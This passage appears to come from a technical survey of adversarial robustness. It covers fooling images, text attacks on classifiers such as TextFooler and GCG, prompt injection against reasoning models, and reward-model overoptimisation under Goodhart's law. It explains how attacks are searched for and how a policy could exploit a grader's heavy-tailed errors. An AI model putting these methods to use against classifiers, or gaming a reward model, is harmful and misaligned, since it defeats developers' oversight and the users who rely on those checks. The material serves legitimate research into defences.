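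"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also tested adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class. On MNIST, an evolutionary algorithm still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class. The network had partly learned to detect how an image was made, which might not help against fooling images made in another way.

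Some of these images make sense to people once they know the label. In the first experiment of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people saw 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and often guessed correctly which label the network had chosen. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on which alternative labels people are offered. For example, someone who sees red stitching on white may choose "baseball" over "bagel" without seeing a baseball.

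*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by changing the image a lot while keeping the classifier's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the correct label for every image, with almost total confidence, at ℓ2 distances of up to 16, about nine times the standard budget. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as vulnerable. People recognised 85% of the unmodified images but only 8% of the most altered ones. Only five people took part, and the 8% comes from 12 judgements, but most of those were "cannot tell".

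The model's confidence did not reveal these images. A detector that measured how far an image's internal features were from those of normal images caught all of them. When the attacker added that distance to the optimisation, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Images with no recognisable content have no correct class, so they can't be used to test whether a classifier places the boundary between two classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this using images that people could usually classify consistently. They took four ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained at 4/255 and with robust accuracies from 42% to 62%, and searched for images to which two of them assigned different classes with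 high confidence.

The images came from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers chose two classes A and B and searched for numbers that minimised

−log P₁(A) − log P₂(B),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities given by the first and second classifier. If the first is 90% sure of "lion" and the second 80% sure of "race car", the total is 0.33. It approaches zero only when both are nearly certain. The search needed only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients couldn't obstruct it. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, the experiment had 1,008 images.

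Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so each image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes and rated their confidence. The table shows how often different predictions matched a participant's choice.

| Prediction | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those designed to make it disagree with another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
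| Each of the four classifiers | Those designed for the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 further robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |
| Another single participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

The four classifiers' scores in the first row had to average about 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each human choice. A single classifier could still score much higher, and one scored 85.5% to 87.9% in a simulation where its preferences determined the human answers. In the actual experiment, none of the four matched people's choices clearly better than the others, even on images where all ten participants agreed. A finer measure that included confidence found a weak match with people for two of the four.

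The 17 further classifiers are better evidence of a general gap, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, 14 percentage points less than participants agreed with one another. But similar classifiers disagreed on these images, so 67.3% isn't an estimate of agreement on ordinary photographs. The comparison also favours people, since nobody optimised the images to make people disagree.

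Participants had to choose between two options and could not give answers such as "neither", although they could say that they were guessing. The images all came from BigGAN, so they were small, slightly unnatural and in one style, and the experiment used only eight classes. All the classifiers had been developed for the same ImageNet benchmark, with changes of up to 4/255, so other kinds of robustness might give different results.

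### Stability and correctness

Robustness tests measure whether a classifier keeps the right answer under every small allowed change to an ordinary image. Correctness far from natural inputs is a different property, which requires the classifier to agree with people on any image they can label, however unlike the training data. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training rewards stability under small changes but gives no direct guidance on this broader agreement with people.

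A classifier can have a good deal of either property without the other. The robust classifiers in that experiment were fairly stable under small changes to photographs but often labelled the generated images differently from people. CLIP, by contrast, recognises most paintings and cartoons but fails under tiny adversarial changes.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the 17 further classifiers. A modest correlation could go undetected in a sample this small, but a high rank on a robustness leaderboard does not establish that a classifier is right on unusual images.

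When developers test a reward model with small edits to a response, they can reuse the judgement of the original response if the edits preserve its meaning. They need new judgements for responses far from the original, including the gibberish that some reward models score highly.

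## Measuring the robustness of language classifiers

To measure a text classifier's robustness, researchers have to decide which changes to a text don't change its correct label, which is harder than for images. People can't see a one-step change in a pixel's brightness, but even the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a visible character. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since deleting "not" can reverse a review and a paraphrase can replace every word while keeping the meaning.

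Text therefore has no real counterpart to a budget of 8/255. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) instead propose four kinds of constraint, under which an attacker may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, keep most of the characters, or avoid making a reader suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the situation. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, but someone posting insults under a false name may not.

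An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" hardly changes a sentence's meaning, but it changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. Testers therefore need to check whether each text's original label is still correct after the attack.

### How text attacks search

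There is no small step from "good" towards "fine", so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient as PGD does with pixels. The attacker has to choose among separate candidate texts, and there are usually far too many to try. If each of W words has T possible replacements, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1,

as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, note. A sentence of 20 words with ten synonyms for each has about 6.7 × 10²⁰ altered versions. An attack is therefore defined by its search space (the edits it allows), its search method and its budget, which testers often count in queries, or runs of the classifier.

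Character edits are the simplest search space. The attacker swaps, adds or deletes letters until the classifier no longer recognises a word that a person can still read.

Synonym substitution replaces whole words. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, then tries to replace the words one at a time, starting with the most important. It considers up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech for each word and rejects any that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score. It stops when the classifier's predicted label changes. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights.

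Jin and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT, a Google language model often adapted for classification. BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 17% of the words replaced and an average of 166 queries per review. When they replaced the same share of words but picked the words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so chosen changes do far more damage than random ones of the same size, as they do with pixels.

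An attacker who has the weights can search more efficiently. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, v, so the straight-line approximation behind FGSM also works for swaps, with g again standing for the gradient of the loss:

change in loss ≈ g · (v(new) − v(old)).

HotFlip, a method from 2017, uses a gradient-based estimate to rank possible replacements. The estimate is rough because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and a replacement is a large one. Later methods such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore use the estimate only to make a shortlist. They run the model on the shortlisted texts, keep the best one and repeat.

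Finally, an attacker can leave the original text unchanged and insert new text, such as an ordinary sentence or a string of optimised tokens. This makes the label easier to check, since everything that determined it is still there.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. For classifiers, testers usually count only inputs that the model labelled correctly beforehand, because otherwise ordinary mistakes would look like successful attacks. Accuracy after the attack is then

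natural accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

For BERT on film reviews, the success rate is 1 − 11.5/86.0, or 86.6%.

That figure counts every edited text that passed TextFooler's automatic checks and changed the classifier's prediction, but some of the new predictions were reasonable. In one review, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the edited review to be negative.

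Estimates of how well attacks preserve a text's meaning depend on what researchers ask people. Jin and colleagues had people label film reviews before and after their attack, TextFooler, altered them, and the labels matched 92% of the time. Morris and colleagues asked directly whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and the average score was 3.28 out of 5, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". They then raised the minimum similarity for words and sentences to levels at which people did agree, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Requiring swapped words to be close synonyms had the largest effect, and without this requirement the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%.

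Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people individual word replacements with a few words of context and asked whether the meaning stayed the same. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". At this rate, all the replacements in an attack that makes three would score above 5 only 0.24³, or 1.4%, of the time. By this reasoning, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful examples from four attacks don't preserve the meaning.

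The low scores for meaning are compatible with the 92% agreement on labels, because a review can lose its exact meaning and still be clearly positive, and robust accuracy depends only on the label. But the 92% comes from just 100 altered reviews, each read by two people, and those reviews were optimised against an older kind of network than BERT. The low scores suggest that many of TextFooler's successes rely on odd text that BERT had never seen in training. Hauser and colleagues found that adding random word replacements to the training data cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews from 90% to 30% and barely changed natural accuracy.

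The search space and budget also affect the result. Yoo and colleagues attacked the same BERT model on Yelp reviews with several search methods and three sources of synonyms, each with its own similarity checks. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word first | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
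| Best single replacement at each step | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Keep the eight best texts at each step | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Recombine a population of 60 texts | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Changing which synonyms an attack can use changes its success rate by up to 58 percentage points, while changing the search method changes it by at most 21. With the strictest set of synonyms, using about 100 times as many queries raises the success rate by only 13.5 points. A new attack may therefore have a higher success rate only because its constraints are looser. Morris and colleagues found that this was why TextFooler had appeared stronger than an earlier attack. When both followed the same constraints, the earlier attack's search method did better.

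As with images, weak attacks can make a text classifier look safe. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a spam filter built from a smaller version of BERT against mild word substitutions, extra spaces and a short harmless phrase. The filter generally still classified the messages as spam with high confidence, but the paper warns that this doesn't show robustness to other manipulation. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) allow up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts at each, or up to about 131,000 candidates per attack, because smaller budgets made models seem more robust than they were.

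Their work includes reward models, which have no label to flip. When they edit a rejected response, the attack succeeds if the response then scores above the chosen one. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response, any increase in its score counts as a success. The second rule is much easier to satisfy, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to attack. They turned pretrained language models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning on 20,000 examples per task. Ten of the models belong to Pythia, an open family designed for research on scale. These ten have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights as classifiers, and all were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. The others belong to the newer Qwen2.5 family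 and have 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. The table shows the lowest natural accuracy recorded for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Task | Question for the classifier | Pythia, 7.6M | Pythia, 11.6B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
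| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | In which is it less harmful? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% | – | – |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | – | – |

Howe and colleagues used three attacks, all of which add a short string to the end of the text. One tries ten random tokens at a time, up to 1,280 times. GCG optimises ten tokens using gradients. BEAST doesn't use gradients. It builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions at each step. The instructions for PasswordMatch and WordLength tell the model to ignore anything after the second item, so the added string can't change the right answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand.

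Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam. Safety applications have similar problems. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) found large losses of accuracy under attack, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the benefit of a larger language model depends on the attack.

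These success rates can't be compared between tasks, because the researchers adjusted the strength of GCG for each task to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%. They used ten rounds on Spam and IMDB, but two were enough for Helpful and Harmless, which use human preferences between responses, the same kind of data that developers use to train reward models.

The attacker's compute had a far more regular effect. For each model, the relationship was close to

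log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(compute) + b,

where p is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a were 1, an attack with a 1% success rate would reach 9% with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. A low success rate at one budget therefore gives little assurance about a much larger one. Larger Pythia models took more rounds to attack, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Every round costs more compute on a larger model, so larger models in both families were more expensive to attack.

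### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. When sampling from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and those the model still got wrong. They also made the attack stronger from round to round.

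On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unmodified text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image experiments, where robust training typically lowered it. This is probably because stray tokens at the end of an email contain nothing useful, so a classifier can learn to ignore them without giving up a feature that helps on ordinary emails.

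Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute because generating and training on each example takes more of it. They kept any initial advantage but did not increase it.

Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, but their robustness depended on where the attacker put the adversarial string. When the researchers moved it from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

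### The balance between attack and defence

Both sides can buy better results with more compute, so Howe and colleagues compared the rates. For each model, they plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that

attack compute = c × (defence compute)^s,

where s is the slope and c is a constant. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs. All the slopes in the study were below 1.

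With an illustrative slope of 0.5, if the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only ten times as much (100^0.5) to get the same success rate. The defender has to quadruple its compute to double what the attacker needs. If both sides double their compute, the success rate rises.

The slope describes how the compute needed for attack and defence grows, not which side needs more to begin with. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the study, Gleave (2024) said that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. However, a developer trains once and protects every input, while the plotted attack compute is for a single input, so an attacker who needs many successes has to use that much compute many times.

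Howe and colleagues still think that defence could win at larger scale, because the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left. For the same defence compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. A developer who makes the model larger and also trains it for longer moves to a higher line as well as further along it. In the example above, 100 times the training raised the compute an attacker needs tenfold. If moving to a larger model raised it tenfold again, the total increase would be 100-fold, matching the increase in training, and anything beyond that would favour the defender.

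This is an extrapolation from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion weights. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, and larger models are more valuable targets. But the study used a simple form of adversarial training, and more efficient methods might improve the defender's position.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the Pythia data using a method fixed in advance. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much defence compute. It would need ten times as much pretraining compute, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so defence would use a smaller share of total compute as models grow. This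 supports the case for defence at scale, but only for a fixed target and a known attack. The number of training rounds also varied with model size, which may have affected the exponent.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects robustness in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that also contained planted instructions.

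On tasks like these, where the right behaviour is unambiguous, more reasoning generally reduced the success rate of attacks, often to near zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, so they did not need to anticipate what an attacker might do, as adversarial training requires. More reasoning also tends to improve answers on ordinary inputs.

More reasoning did not always make models more robust. In some tests, the first small increase in reasoning made attacks more successful, possibly because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could look for requests that the rules didn't clearly cover, and extra reasoning did not always help. Some attacks also aimed to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues argue that reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar input, but the model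 must already know the rule and be able to distinguish instructions from the material it is judging. An LLM judge with a vague grading guide may therefore gain much less from extra reasoning than a model checking a sum.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in openly available reasoning models when the attacker inserted instructions into the input. But when the intermediate reasoning steps counted as well as the final answer, robustness fell as the models reasoned for longer. So whether longer reasoning makes a system safer can depend on whether a person or another program reads or acts on those steps.

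Extra reasoning may also work best in models that are already robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its tests of models that process both images and text, those with more adversarial training gained more from extra compute. If this is right, developers can't rely on reasoning to replace adversarial training, because part of the benefit of reasoning depends on that training.

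## Optimisation pressure and overoptimisation

Attacks on text classifiers succeed more often when the attacker has more compute. Reward models have a similar weakness, because a harder search for high scores also turns up more of the reward model's errors. Suppose a grader gives top marks to a wrong answer once in every 1,000 samples, and slightly lower marks to every correct answer. The probability that best-of-n sampling keeps a wrong answer is then

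1 − 0.999^n,

or 9.5% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000 and 99.3% for n = 5,000.

The grader's average error on ordinary samples is tiny throughout. A low average error therefore doesn't ensure low regret, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible one. The average error depends on the starting policy's responses, while regret depends on the optimised policy's responses. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) demonstrates a related failure in control tasks. Researchers often judge a learned reward only by the policy they trained alongside it. When McKinney and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new policies from a random start, the training could fail. A new policy may reach situations that the first one never visited.

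### Measuring optimisation pressure

The number of samples measures the pressure in best-of-n sampling, but reinforcement learning has no equivalent number. KL divergence applies to both, and for best-of-n it follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than a given one. For that response to be the best of n, the other n − 1 samples must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under the new distribution. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

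KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 takes 60 times as many samples but adds only about 4 nats. The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score, and ties make the true figure lower. In the earlier arithmetic example, which had only three possible responses, best-of-16 moves the policy by 1.57 nats.

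KL divergence also measures how far a policy must move to exploit a rare error. If a policy gives some type of response with probability q, making it always do so requires a divergence of at least log(1/q) nats, or 6.9 nats for the grader's one-in-1,000 error. Even a limit of 3 nats would let the policy give those wrong answers more than half the time.

### A measured rise and fall

To measure how much pressure a reward model can withstand, researchers need gold scores for many optimised responses, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of people. This gold model, with 6 billion weights, compared pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion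 weights against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, and the starting policy has a gold reward of zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

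The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2bd = 0, so

d = a / 2b, with a gold reward of a² / 4b.

For reinforcement learning, it means a − b × log d − b = 0, so

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold reward of b × e^(a/b − 1).

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples. It is still 1.16 with 60,000 samples and returns to zero only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. With these values, a developer would run out of compute long before best-of-n made the responses worse than the starting policy's. Compute limits reinforcement learning less because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

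The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Any further gap between the gold model and what people want could make overoptimisation worse in practice.

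### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold a fixed across sizes and let only b fall as the models grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak because b appears in an exponent. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

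More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

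A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, since a larger policy might be expected to exploit a reward model sooner, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes, neither close to those of current models.

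The KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

They also found that KL divergence can't be used to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and it also needed more divergence before it overoptimised. A policy can change its wording in ways that don't affect any reward, which adds divergence without adding pressure, while a small, well-aimed change can add pressure with little divergence. Proxy reward gained is a better common scale. The two methods looked more alike on that scale, although reinforcement learning started with a larger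 gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak in gold reward.

The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k.

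The last term is the gain from the new reward models. In the formula, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to this gain, but the formula doesn't hold for very short rounds, so it must fail at some point.

### Forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

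- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to unusual cases where the ordinary relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. Longer answers may be better across the training data, for example, but not at ten times the usual length.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without one causing the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
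- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure, as a policy would if it deliberately wrote what it expected a grader to overrate.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour that may not show up in ordinary data.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold reward mainly to extremal effects, and they interpret the smaller b for larger reward models as greater robustness. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a grader, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that are. The curves alone can't confirm this account, because different mechanisms can produce the same shape.

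### When half the gain is real

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let the proxy reward be the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with a proxy reward of x, the average gold reward is

x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If gold reward and noise have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. For instance, if both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 responses has an average proxy reward of 4.58, of which 2.29 is gold reward and 2.29 is noise. More samples would raise both, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in gold reward.

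A falling correlation between proxy and gold reward can be a misleading sign of trouble here. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation among the highest-scoring responses shrinks towards zero, even though their average gold reward keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. In their weak case, the gold reward stays below some level short of its maximum. In their strong case, optimisation drives it to its minimum.

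### Heavy-tailed error

If the error in a score is normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires a good response as well as a large error in its favour. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, a single huge error can account for the whole score.

The table compares the two cases. In both, the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error either has the same distribution or is heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x³ of exceeding any x above 1.

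| Responses with a proxy reward above | Average gold reward, normal error | Average gold reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, mild selection helps, but strong selection undoes the benefit. Scores above 10 are easy to find, because roughly one response in 1,000 has one, compared with about one in a trillion if the error were normally distributed.

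Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this pattern is general. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the proxy reward grows without limit while the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to the starting policy's average.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. In the example, errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to one in 1,000 adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence and increases its average proxy reward by 1.5. Raising the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 adds only 0.0003 nats and increases the average proxy reward by 15. The policy can get more proxy reward for less divergence by using larger errors less often. Its gold reward hardly changes, because it behaves as before almost all the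 time. Kwa and colleagues note that training wouldn't necessarily find such a policy, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules it out.

The tail of the error also affects how selective a developer can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that when the error is heavy-tailed, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, about as selective as best-of-7. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of quality come close to.

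### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and they also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Although the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too.

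They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a faster variant of GCG, the gradient-based attack described earlier. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger search might find higher scores, since they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

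Another theorem in the paper shows that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no maximum, weakening the KL penalty makes the gold reward rise without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because responses that a reward model overrates may also tend to be bad. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

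Dependence between the error and the gold reward can cause severe overoptimisation even when the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a large error than from a high gold reward, so almost all the top-scoring responses are mediocre ones, with a gold reward of at most 1.

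Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where optimisation drives the gold reward to its minimum of zero, because large errors occur mainly on responses with a low gold reward. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail. In one setting, raising the proxy threshold tenfold cuts the average gold reward by a factor of 100, and with a lighter tail the factor is 1,000. To establish that a reward model is safe to optimise, developers would therefore need to know which responses it overrates as well as the tail of its scores.

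### How much optimisation the data can support

The amount of preference data also limits what optimisation can achieve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a simple model of this. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and can move the policy by at most K nats. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, so its average gold reward is μ.

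The limit on the gain over μ comes from two arguments, one about the divergence and one about the data.

1. For any positive number t, a standard inequality from information theory states that t × gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^(t(R − μ)), where R is the gold reward. For a normal distribution, that logarithm is t²σ²/2.
2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
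3. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM suit the prompt on average. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain.
4. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected advantage of the best suitable response among those compared, or zero if none is better than average. The calculation in steps 1 and 2 also limits this, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

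Together these give

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01 (a value chosen for illustration), log(1 + 2pM) = log 6,001, or about 8.7 nats. The gain can't exceed 4.2σ. Moving the policy by more than 8.7 nats, the equivalent of best-of-n with about 16,000 samples, doesn't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset, the formula is more useful for predicting how the limit grows with the number of comparisons than for setting a KL budget.

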